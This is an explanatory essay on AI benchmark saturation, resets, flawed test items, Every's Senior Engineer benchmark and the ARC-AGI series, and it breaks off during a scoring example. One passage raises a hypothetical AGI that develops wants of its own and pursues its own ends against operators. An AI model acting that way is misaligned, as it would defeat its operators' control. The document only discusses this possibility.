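# How changing a benchmark's task, prompt or grading resets AI progress, and what that says about capability trends

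## What a benchmark fixes, and what saturation means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of running and scoring them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models and track progress, and AI companies publish the scores when they release a model. For a long time the best known was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from virology to law. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the best model scored 43.9% when the test appeared in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting MMLU scores. Researchers then build a harder benchmark, the same models do badly on it, and scores start rising again. How much this cycle shows about AI depends on what a benchmark keeps fixed, which is easiest to examine in a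 small home-made one.

### From a broken product to a score

Dan Shipper runs Every, a company of almost thirty people that publishes a newsletter and makes software. He "vibe coded" one of its products, a collaborative writing tool called Proof, by describing what he wanted in plain English and letting an AI write the code. Proof kept going down and duplicating documents, and Shipper eventually needed a senior engineer to fix it. This kind of work is open-ended because someone has to work out whether the problem has one cause or fifty, whether to repair or rebuild, what to do with people's documents in the meantime, and when to stop.

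*After Automation* (2026), Shipper's essay for Every, describes how the company turned the episode into a test called the Senior Engineer benchmark. This required several decisions, each of which left something out.

Every first set the task, which was to rewrite the code as it stood before the repair. This frozen copy has no users and no outage in progress, and the biggest decision, whether to rewrite at all, has already been made. Shipper himself says the task also leaves out whether to do the rewrite now or later, which parts to keep, how to go back if it fails, and what happens to existing data.

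The prompt's wording contains a good deal of guidance, even though it reads like an exasperated amateur's complaint. The writer proposes a structural rewrite from first principles, places the trouble around live document collaboration, and asks for the "invariants", the properties that must hold everywhere in the code. The writer had already done part of the diagnosis, so the score doesn't show whether the model could have done that part itself.

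A model also needs tools and a way to keep track of what it is doing. The software that supplies these is called the harness. It passes observations to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Where a harness had no built-in way to keep a goal, Every added an automated "babysitter" that sends the model a message whenever it stops, asking whether it has finished. Some of the persistence reflected in the final score therefore comes from the babysitter rather than the model.

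Shipper grades the model's work by comparing it with two rewrites by human senior engineers. An equally sound design that differs from both may lose marks, and a grade given the same day cannot show whether the new version would still work a month later.

The final element is the human baseline, the score of the people the models are compared with. According to Every, a senior engineer scores in the high 80s or low 90s out of 100, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 62 on its best run, about 30 points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. But the two engineers used AI for their rewrites. If the human score comes from those rewrites, as seems likely, the remaining gap is between a model and engineers using AI, whereas most readers will assume the engineers worked without it.

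Shipper's word for what the makers settle before the model starts is the "frame", and it is a handy one.

Larger benchmarks make the same decisions for many problems at once. SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws on resolved bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of a report and the code as it was before the fix, and must produce a change that passes hidden tests. Some tests check that the bug is fixed, and others check that nothing else has broken. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that expert engineers reviewed 1,699 of these problems in 2024 and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. Some of the problems they kept were still flawed. In one, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In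 another, the tests cover three bugs, but the report describes only one.

The likely reason is that nobody wrote these reports as exam questions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the successor test SWE-Bench Pro, points out that the reports and fixes came out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, and that the tests were written to validate one particular change. Without those exchanges, a report may not match the fix or the tests.

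Building a benchmark properly takes a lot of effort and money. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, note that the makers of OSWorld, which tests models on operating a computer, reported spending twice as much effort per task on the checker as on the task itself. METR, a research group that times programmers on the tasks it sets for models, pays them at least $50 an hour. Lee estimates that a single human baseline for a 160-hour task would therefore cost $8,000 or more, assuming someone would agree to do it. Benchmarks therefore tend to use tasks that are self-contained and easy to check, whereas much real work is tied to other people's work and has goals that change along the way.

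### Measuring saturation

A benchmark stops being useful for comparison when the best models all score about the same. People call this saturation and usually judge it by eye. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, defines and quantifies it. Under its definition, a benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation, which a new kind of model may well end. The definition does not depend on human-level performance, since models can all be better than people and still differ measurably from one another.

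Their index starts from the leaderboard. Let s₁ be the best score, s₅ the fifth best (both as fractions) and n the number of questions. Any score on a finite test carries some luck of the draw, and the standard error measures how much. For the difference between the two scores the study takes it to be

SE = √( [ s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅) ] / √n )

The gap between first and fifth, in units of this error, is

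R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

and the saturation index is

S = exp(−R²)

When the gap is much smaller than the error, R is near 0 and S is near 1. As the gap grows, S drops quickly towards 0. In the study, S values of 0.7 or more count as "high" and those of 0.9 or more as "very high".

On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the leading model scored 99.2% and the fifth scored 98.2%. Multiplying each score by its error rate gives 0.992 × 0.008 = 0.0079 and 0.982 × 0.018 = 0.0177, which add up to 0.0256. Dividing that sum by √500, or 22.4, gives 0.00115, whose square root is 0.034. The one-point lead therefore gives R = 0.010 / 0.034 ≈ 0.30 and S = exp(−0.30²) ≈ 0.92, which is very high saturation.

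The formula divides by √n, whereas a textbook standard error divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues explain that their benchmarks run from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with plain n the largest would look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. Using √n makes the error bar several times wider than usual. The table shows five of the study's own examples, and its last column repeats the calculation with plain n.

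| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | R | S | R with plain n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly refreshed questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | 8.7 |

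A difference is conventionally considered real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. LiveCodeBench's difference easily exceeds that threshold with the ordinary error bar, yet its saturation is labeled high on the index. MATH-500's difference doesn't exceed the threshold either way, although its index with plain n would be 0.14, which would be labeled "low" in the study. The order of the benchmarks is fairly robust to replacing √n with n, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two rankings, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks keep their labels.

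The index also covers only half of the definition. It treats the best observed score as the highest attainable one, so the top-scoring model always counts as being at the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table even though its top scores are around 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation.

### What the study found

The researchers found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports, used only text, and had clear scoring and a usable leaderboard. They then added some to cover more languages and more open-ended tasks, which brought the total to 60. A team of 23 annotators recorded 14 properties of each benchmark that might affect saturation, such as age, size, language, and who wrote the questions.

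Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high. Using plain n can only lower the index, so "nearly half" is best read as the most these leaderboards support.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that considered the properties together. In the raw data, 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five, a modest difference that is not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how S is calculated. With the same scores, a larger n gives a larger R and so a smaller S.

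The negative results have drawn more notice. Benchmarks with private test sets, whose questions the makers keep secret so that models cannot train on them, were about as saturated as public ones, but the sample included only four, too few to show that secrecy has no effect. The comparison between 28 multiple-choice tests and 31 tests with free-form answers is much better balanced, and Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference there either. Multilingual benchmarks were on average 16 months younger, which may explain why they seemed more durable. Tests written by experts did hold up better than others of similar age.

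Researchers who have the result of every task don't need the √n device. Dong and colleagues compared agents on SWE-bench Verified task by task. In September 2024 the top ten spanned 19.2 points and fell into three distinguishable groups; two years later the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed one group. Agents still had room to improve, since no single agent passed more than about 80% of the tasks, while the ten together passed 91%. Much of the difficulty in telling agents apart came from the grading. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions, and this rate varied between agents by about 2 points, several times the typical gap between neighbours on the leaderboard.

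The same authors also show that saturation can come from the scoring rule alone. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which a solution can always be improved a little. Scoring runs by contest performance separates the top models clearly, and a version of the index is 0.07. The index rises to 1.00 when the same runs are scored as pass or fail against the median human contestant.

If models reach the top of a sound test, they can do what it tests, so saturation is not bad news in itself. In slides on their study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) say the worst case is a saturated benchmark with known flaws, because people then believe that a question about capability is settled.

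### Ceilings below 100%

MMLU has such flaws. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 of its questions, 100 from each subject. They estimate that 6.49% of the whole test is defective. Some questions are unintelligible because a program split them in the wrong place, some have two right answers or none, and others have the wrong answer in the key. The key for one logic question marks a formula as correct and an equivalent one, differing only in its brackets, as incorrect. Virology had the highest error rate, at 57% of the questions checked.

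A student who got every sound question right and every defective one wrong would therefore score 93.5%, roughly where Lee puts the practical ceiling. The leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. A model could score above 93.5%, since one that guessed at the defective questions would get about a quarter of them right and average about 95% overall, and one that had memorised the faulty key could score higher still. Gema and colleagues suspect some of this, because in law and formal logic, models did at least as well on the defective questions as on the sound ones. The errors also affect rankings. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model ranked 16th in virology on all questions and joint first on the sound ones.

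Errors are more common in harder tests, presumably because fewer people can check the answers. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a successor to MMLU. They could confirm 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised version, with no change to the models.

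As models improve, they answer more of the sound questions correctly, so defective questions also make up a growing share of those that remain. *MMGist* (2026), a study of tests that combine images and text, ran 12 models on 23,250 questions. All 12 failed 695 of them, and a check by hand found that 27.8% of those were defective. An earlier survey of ten major benchmarks had put the average rate of wrong labels at 3.3%. Failures on a benchmark's last unsolved questions are therefore the least informative about the model.

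Flawed tasks in coding benchmarks can lower scores or raise them. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model could not reliably solve and found 59.4% materially flawed. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which would suggest a ceiling near 84%. But ten agents together passed 91%, so some solved tasks that should have been close to impossible. One plausible explanation is that models had seen the published fixes in training, which OpenAI found evidence of. OpenAI also judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks broken, though the best pass rate was already 80.3%. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because "broken" there includes tasks with tests so lax that an incomplete solution passes.

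Mistakes are not the only cause of score ceilings. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that a task has a limit wherever the right answer depends on something absent from the prompt, such as a reader's taste. Majumdar applies the saturation index by type of task and finds that most writing benchmarks are highly saturated well below full marks, while saturated mathematics benchmarks have top scores near 100%. This pattern fits the theory, but a leaderboard from a single moment would look the same if today's models had merely stalled.

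### Resets

A reset is a change of frame that brings top scores down while the models stay the same. There are four things to change:

- The prompt: the same job in other words, or with fewer hints about where to look.
- The task: other questions, longer jobs, or a decision that used to be made in advance and now falls to the model.
- The harness: fewer tools, less memory, no babysitter.
- The grading: stricter tests, a higher pass mark, or a different judge.

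Shipper expects that his benchmark's scores would drop close to zero if the prompt only told the model to fix the errors that keep appearing.

The human baseline is not on the list because changing the comparison group affects how to interpret a score of 62, but not the score itself. The exception is when the humans' work is also the standard for grading, as at Every. Changing the frame doesn't always lower scores. Correcting the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam changed both questions and grading, and scores went up.

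A new version of a benchmark often changes several parts at once, so researchers cannot tell from a 50-point fall alone which change caused it. Nor can they tell how much harder the new version is, because 90% on the old version and 40% on the new one are scores on different scales. Researchers try to align these scales with tools such as item response models, which are formulas that relate a model's ability to a task's difficulty.

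## The view that people who set the problems stay ahead

There is no obvious limit to how often people can reset a benchmark, and Shipper bases an argument about the future of work on this. In *After Automation*, which Every published on 21 May 2026, he accepts that AI scores are rising exponentially and will keep rising, but he thinks it is a mistake to conclude from this that models are about to replace the experts who set their problems. He calls this mistake "chart psychosis". His own company has automated everything it can, and its staff seem to have more to do than ever.

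### The argument

1. Measuring a model means freezing a problem. Without a prompt a model does nothing, so nobody can observe what it can do "by itself", only how it responds to a particular prompt.
2. Once models have mastered the frozen problem, its makers can easily swap it for one that models fail. They look for a prompt that current models handle badly, but not so badly that scores cannot start to rise.
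3. Progress resumes inside the new frame, until models master that one too.
4. Mastery makes the work cheap, so many more people attempt it. They all use the same few models, trained on work that others have already done, and the results look alike and rarely quite suit the case at hand. Demand grows for experts who can make them suit it.
5. Those experts, using AI themselves, meet problems that did not come up while the work was scarce. In dealing with these problems they set the next frame.
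6. A high score therefore shows that models have caught up with a problem someone set. It doesn't show that they have caught up with the person who set it, or as Shipper puts it, "the frame is not the framer".

The part about measurement could be true even if machines did all the paid work. Shipper's optimism about jobs comes from the economic part. In his example, a future model can rewrite a broken application with one click, so founders and product managers spend an afternoon trying it on tools they would otherwise have patched. Most of the results will be poor. A senior engineer will have to decide which rewrites should happen, whether to keep the database, and whether the broken feature has so few users that it should be deleted. The next version of the test would then include those decisions. Shipper expects models to learn to make them too, everyone to panic briefly, and a new gap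 to appear that nobody had noticed.

His evidence for the economic part comes mostly from Every. Operations staff there now write code and engineers write essays, and a specialist has to review the work and sometimes redo it. In one week in May, an AI agent closed 81 of 202 customer-support conversations without a human, which left the support manager more time for difficult cases and for improving the system. The agents also need maintenance. One slide-making automation relies on 24 "skills" and 18 scripts, and costs $62 per deck. Outside the company, Shipper points to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent project that had received 44,469 proposed code changes by the middle of May. Kubernetes, one of the most popular open-source projects, received 5,200 in all of 2022.

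These examples make it plausible that AI leads people to attempt more. They are weaker evidence that experts gain from it, because a count of proposed changes doesn't show how many hours people spent reviewing them or whether anyone paid for that time. In *We Automated Everything With AI and Tripled Our Headcount*, an interview recorded the day after the essay appeared, Shipper says Every has grown from four people to around thirty since the days of GPT-3. But Every sells writing and training about AI, so it would probably have grown during an AI boom whatever AI was doing to employment elsewhere.

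### What happens with AGI

Shipper takes seriously the possibility that a sufficiently capable AI might choose its own problems rather than rely on people to set them. He expects someone to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as an agent so useful that it makes economic sense never to turn it off. Such an agent would have to keep learning and would move from one frame to another without help. But he argues that it would still be pursuing a goal that a person had given it, whether a narrow one such as improving a web page's sales or a broad one such as finding new scientific ideas.

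Shipper separates autonomy, the ability to carry out a task alone, from agency, by which he means wanting things for oneself. A toddler is worse than a language model at almost every task adults care about, but wants, without being asked, to hold a red balloon in front of a fan to see what happens. AI companies have little reason to sell a product with wants of its own. In the interview, Shipper acknowledges a large literature on why nobody can prove that AI systems will never develop such wants. He answers that AI development as a whole has so far moved towards compliance, and that the industry's incentives will keep it moving that way. He says in the essay that his argument would no longer hold if models came to pursue their own ends against the wishes of any operator.

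This reply changes what "ahead" means. The senior engineer in the earlier example is ahead because she can make decisions that the model makes badly. Under AGI, people could be worse than the machine at every task, including choosing problems, and still be "ahead" because the machine works for them. In the same way, someone who commissions a house sets the architect's goal but may know nothing about building.

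Shipper makes the same shift when discussing Zeno's paradox. In the paradox, Achilles can never catch a tortoise that has a head start, because whenever he reaches the place where it was, it has moved on a little. (Achilles does catch a real tortoise, since the ever-shorter intervals add up to a finite time.) Shipper first compares people to the tortoise, with millions of years of evolution as their head start, then drops the comparison as "a confused thought experiment". In the revised version, the model overtakes the person and wins the race, then stops and waits for an instruction, because only the person had thought of it as a race. People therefore lose the permanent lead in ability that the first comparison gave them and keep only the job of deciding what to do next.

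### The Senior Engineer benchmark

Shipper's main example is the test that Every made from Proof, his broken writing tool. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), a page published with the leaderboard on 9 June, describes the test more fully than the essay does.

Proof lets several people edit a document at once, so it always needs a single current version. It lacked one because database records, copies made from them, repair routines and the live document could all change what counted as the text, which caused crashes and duplicates. A good rewrite makes one of these the authority, derives the others from it and deletes the code that is no longer needed. Every froze the code as it stood on 17 March 2026 and barred models from the web and from later versions, where they might have found the human repair. The model starts with a prompt for a plan only. An operator then tells it to carry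 out the plan, and graders score the result out of 100.

| What earns points | Maximum | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear governing rule and a good plan | 20 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 15 | 17 |
| A smaller, simpler system | 25 | 2 | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Every way of editing goes through the same authority | 10 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| No unfinished parts or surviving rival authorities | 17 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 13 |
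| Proof of correctness, with past failures still covered | 25 | 10 | 7 | 14 | 24 |
| Edits survive restarts and clean-up | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 33.5 | 62.5 | 63 | 91 |

The row scores are only a rough guide, because Every reconstructed them afterwards and made them add up to the official totals. They do match Shipper's remark that most agents can see what the rewrite should look like and then patch the old code anyway. Opus 4.7 earned well over half the points for its plan and almost none for simplifying. Fable 5 scored 57.5 points higher, and 33 of those points come from simplifying the system and removing rival authorities. Only 4.5 come from the plan, which is the part of the rubric closest to framing, although the plan score also had less room to rise than those two.

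Two senior engineers rewrote the same code with AI assistance and scored 89 and 96. Every used their work to calibrate the rubric. One worked within the existing product's constraints and paid attention to past failures, while the other built a smaller core from scratch. Fable 5 scored 91, between the two engineers.

In the essay, Shipper guessed that models would score in the 80s and 90s within a year. Anthropic released Fable 5 nineteen days later. MBI Deep Dives' *Automation's Asymptote*, a reply written the day after the release, praises the essay but notes that even Shipper underestimated the pace of progress. The result makes his argument less reassuring in practice, because an expert whose advantage lasts three weeks has little time to build a career on it. It doesn't refute the argument, which requires models to master each frame eventually.

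The scores need wide error bars, and Every openly gives most of the reasons. The leaderboard shows one selected run per model and doesn't estimate how much a second run would differ. Two AI graders gave the same Opus 4.7 run 29 and 38, a nine-point gap that is larger than the gap between the two human engineers. By that standard, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are tied, and Fable 5 can't be ranked above or below either engineer. The jump from the low 60s to 91 is harder to explain by differences in grading.

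The runs differed in more than the model, though. Fable 5 ran at its maximum effort setting and the others one step lower. GPT-5.5 carried out a plan that Opus 4.7, a competitor's model, had written, so its score of 62.5 partly reflects Opus 4.7's work. (Oddly, GPT-5.5 got 16.5 for the quality of this plan, while Opus 4.7 got 12.5 in its own run.) The operator also gave the models different follow-up instructions. He told Fable 5 to run the tests and check every rule it had named against the code, and it then scored 24 out of 25 for proof of correctness. Shipper writes that asking a model to check its work raises the score, so by his own account the models on this leaderboard worked in somewhat different frames.

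Repeated runs would help with some of this. Senior SWE-Bench, a separate test from the benchmark company Snorkel AI, now gives each model three trials and uses a panel of models as judges to reduce variance (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*).

A later score shows that a rubric with different weights would have ranked the models differently. Parrott (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Our Favorite Model to Collaborate With*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 56 in July, below the older GPT-5.5, although Every's staff found Sol a substantial improvement in daily coding. Sol had produced a complete rewrite, but it added about 12,900 lines spread over four cooperating processes. Shipper's review put nearly all of Sol's deficit against Fable 5 in the two parts of the rubric that reward simplicity. Parrott thinks the score understates how good the model is, though someone who has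 to maintain the added code might disagree.

### The fall to zero

Shipper expects a model to score close to zero if the prompt only asks it to fix the errors, because it would work through them one by one and never consider a rewrite. He presents this as a hypothetical, and neither the essay's main text nor the benchmark's page gives a measured score for such a prompt. The page mentions a "frame-shift proposal", which Every did not grade or include on the leaderboard. Judging by its name, the proposal may be the closest Every has come to trying out a reset.

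The direction of the effect is plausible, but "close to zero" may be too strong. Opus 4.7 mostly patched the old code even when the prompt asked for a rewrite, and it still scored 33.5. Without its points for planning, simplifying and removing rival authorities, it would still have scored 17. A model that fixed errors competently might score about the same, unless the graders gave no credit to a system with the old design.

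A low score under the vaguer prompt would also be hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with. The engineers who scored 89 and 96 were doing a rewrite. An engineer whose client asks only for the errors to stop might also fix them one at a time, and would then fail the rubric despite following the instruction.

Shipper promised to change the frame once models had saturated the test. Fable 5's score seems to meet that condition, but the benchmark's page lists only version 1.0, and Every's September review of the next model, Fable 5.1, gives no Senior Engineer score. The review reports that Fable 5.1 built a working copy of Proof from a single prompt, which Fable 5 had also done in June. That test has no published scale, so its results can't show a reset either.

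### From the modest claim to the strong one

The more modest of the essay's two claims, that a score holds only within its frame, has good support from people with no stake in Shipper's conclusion. Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks, considers results on clean, self-contained tasks hard to generalise to messy work. It gives the example of GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, on which models matched human experts while the economic effects of AI stayed muted. Tests also differ in what they mean by "senior". Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* reports that the best models, including Fable 5, fail to meet its senior-level standard of correctness and taste more than 65% of the time. Fable 5 scored 91 on Every's test for one long job with an operator at hand, so the two results do not contradict each other.

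The strong claim is that some human work "stays structurally ahead of the models" permanently, and that there will be no tipping point when the jobs disappear. Shipper limits this claim to expert knowledge work, which is what he can observe at Every. He has kept to it since Fable 5 appeared, contributing a piece titled "There will be more human work than ever" to a November 2026 debate published by Every. The fact that people can always reset a benchmark is not enough to get from the modest claim to the strong one.

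A test that models fail may measure a skill nobody needs. Every could demand that the rewrite be in an obscure programming language with no comments and no function longer than four lines. Scores would probably fall, and no customer would care. People can also set problems they can't solve. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses a benchmark of real research problems in mathematics that no human had solved when people chose them. A reset is evidence of a human lead only if people do well in the new frame and somebody wants the work done.

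Shipper answers the first half of this by arguing that experts don't invent frames at random. They find them when cheap work creates new difficulties, so somebody already needs the next frame. This is a reasonable description of how software teams behave, but it bases the argument on demand rather than benchmarks, and someone may need the next task done without needing a person to do it. *The Finite Work Fallacy*, from the newsletter offsquare, argues that Every's experience isn't paradoxical because the amount of work was never fixed. When a company automates its most important task, the second most important takes its place. That explains why people near AI stay busy without assuming they have any special ability, but it leaves open whether a person or a machine will do the second task.

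Models may also be able to learn framing, as Shipper largely concedes. He expects them to learn when a rewrite is worthwhile, and he says in the interview that any stated difference between people and models will turn out wrong, because models can train on it once someone has specified it. His exception is whatever people do that they cannot fully articulate. That may well exist, but the claim is hard to test, because any judgement a model fails at counts as evidence of the human edge until the model learns it, and then the edge is assumed to be somewhere else.

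Every's own experience is mixed. Its review, *Claude Fable 5 Is the Best Coding Model in the World*, describes how Shipper gave the model hundreds of survey responses and the company's web statistics. The model identified the biggest problem in turning readers into subscribers and proposed an experiment that no one on the team had suggested. Choosing a problem and a way to test it is close to what the essay reserves for people, though Shipper had asked for the report, and the review doesn't say whether the experiment worked. Sol was much less reliable at this. Parrott found it good at deciding how to carry out a clear assignment but poor at deciding what the assignment should become. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, also tended to add text and interface elements that the task didn't need, according to Every's newsletter *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*. Knowing what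 to leave out thus varies a good deal between models released within months of each other, which is more likely if it is a skill that depends on training than if it is an inherent limit of machines.

Companies are trying to teach models such judgement directly. Platformer's *The website that created an AI clone of its editor in chief* reports that Every built an agent from 30,000 copyedits. So far models imitate the editor only partly. In Parrott's tests, Sol missed important changes and proposed many that were reasonable but unnecessary. In Every's later test on 20 past drafts, Fable 5.1 spotted the editor's exact changes about as often as a sibling model, Opus 5, but then discarded around half of what it had spotted. Shipper would call taste hard to articulate, but 30,000 examples may convey some of it without an explicit description.

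If models learn to frame problems well, Shipper can still reply, as he does about AGI, that someone has to give the machine its goal. That is nearly true by definition for obedient machines, but it would no longer support the prediction about experts. A company could tell its AI to improve sales and let it decide which problems to work on, which experiments to run and which software to rewrite. Somebody would still be in charge, but the senior engineers the essay was meant to reassure may not be needed. The broader the goals people can safely hand over, the less of the framing they will do themselves, and Shipper himself expects those goals to get broader.

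### Needed, but paid less

MBI Deep Dives agrees with much of the essay but objects that experts may earn less even if they remain necessary. Reviewing AI-written code could become the core of an engineer's job, and the number of people who can do it adequately might then grow faster than demand. Meanwhile, each new model learns from the reviewing and framing that people do. The reply leaves open how many experts could keep their economic worth.

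Shipper's own premises partly support this reply. He argues that models make rare skills cheap by learning from finished work, and records of experts reviewing and correcting AI output are also finished work. He mentions that Meta has begun recording its American employees' mouse movements and keystrokes as training data on advanced knowledge work. If past kinds of coding became cheap because models had trained on so many examples, past kinds of reviewing could too. New reviewing problems would keep appearing, as Shipper says, but each might command a high price only briefly. He could answer that demand for reviewers will grow faster than supply, because sorting out the growing amount of mediocre work will take more and more people. Neither the essay nor the reply offers wage data that would settle this.

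Shipper comes close to the objection himself in the interview. Employment has long rested on the assumption that a job gets done only as long as a person keeps doing it. He says that if someone can do the job once and an AI can repeat it from then on, we should think differently about employment and about how to pay certain kinds of workers. He mentions a scheme that pays publishers according to how distinctive their contribution to the training data is, and he and his colleague joke about bringing back pensions. He is more dismissive of layoffs that companies credit to AI, suspecting that those companies are often doing badly or were overstaffed. He also expects customers who want to talk to a human to slow the replacement of call-centre staff, perhaps for a generation. That is a plausible reason for jobs to last a while, but it depends on customers' habits and would hold even if models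 were better than people at setting the problems.

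## The view that resets show what machines still lack: the ARC-AGI series

Shipper expects people to keep finding new frames for as long as AI works for them. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that has reset its own benchmark twice, expects people to run out of new frames eventually. It builds tests that ordinary people can pass and AI systems cannot, and it takes each failure as a sign that machines lack some ability. If nobody can build such a test any more, the foundation will conclude that AGI has arrived.

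### Intelligence as efficiency at learning

François Chollet, who co-founded the organisation with Mike Knoop, set out the theory in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it has had, and how hard it is to apply that experience to the new tasks. Skill at a task is therefore weak evidence of intelligence by itself, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. A program that beats everyone at Go after millions of practice games may be a slower learner than a teenager who plays decently after fifty games.

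ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* derives two rules for test design from this. First, tasks may draw only on "core knowledge", which people have from birth or pick up very early, such as a sense of basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. This rules out language and cultural symbols, which would favour whoever had read more. Second, tasks should be easy for people and hard for AI, because people are the only known example of general intelligence.

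The foundation calls the distance that such tasks reveal the "residual gap". Its technical paper on the latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the gap as a moving target by definition, so the benchmark needs new versions as AI improves. According to Chollet, AGI will be here when it is no longer possible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI".

This view is easier to disprove than Shipper's. He can count any new frame as a sign of the human lead, even one that takes an expert to meet, whereas the foundation can count only frames in which untrained people succeed. The foundation has also named the observation that would end the series. Its use of the word "impossible" is a weakness, because designers who fail to come up with a new test may simply have run out of ideas. The theory also doesn't address whether anybody wants the tasks done, so a remaining gap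 doesn't imply that people have paid work.

### Three versions

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. In 2020 the best of 913 competing teams scored about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports lower scores for language models, with GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024. MMLU scores roughly doubled over the same period. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

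This episode is the best support for the foundation's interpretation of low scores. Four years of ever larger models barely raised the score, and then a new method raised it almost at once, so the earlier models had lacked something that MMLU didn't reveal. High scores are harder to interpret. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, and a year later ARC Prize (2025) gave an award to a network that solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 with only 7 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a language model's size. A specialized network that small isn't generally intelligent, so passing the test can't prove general intelligence.

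ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles kept the same format but took more steps to solve, and solvers had to apply rules in sequence and work out what symbols meant. People now needed about 300 seconds per puzzle. The winner of that year's competition scored 24%. By December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6%, and a system that used additional software to refine the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 54%. By March 2026, the best scores were around 85%.

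The foundation suspects that part of this rise came from training on very similar puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning referred to the numbers ARC uses for each colour, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This can happen without a leak of the secret test. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers by program and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation can't tell whether developers did this on purpose, or how much it helped.

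ARC-AGI-3, which opened on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has up to five keys and an undo button, and may also be able to click on a cell. Nothing explains the rules or the goal. In one game, a key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player must work out that the goal is to reproduce the pattern in the top left corner. Later levels combine what earlier ones taught. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The private ones are harder and deliberately different, so that practising on the public games helps less.

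The official prompt for models is barely longer than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." On the 55 private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.40%), GPT-5.4 (0.20%) and xAI's Grok 4.20 (0.10%).

The foundation changed the task, the prompt and the grading all at once, so the fall from about 85% to below 1% does not by itself show that models lack a major ability. The task went from static to interactive, the prompt no longer included worked examples, the model had to keep track of a long history, and the grading measured efficiency instead of whether an answer was right or wrong.

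### How the games are scored

The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. If people need *h* actions and the model needs *a*, the level score is (*h*/*a*)², so a model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%. Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count more. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

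Take an invented game with three levels (real ones have at least six):

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | stopped at 150 | 0% |

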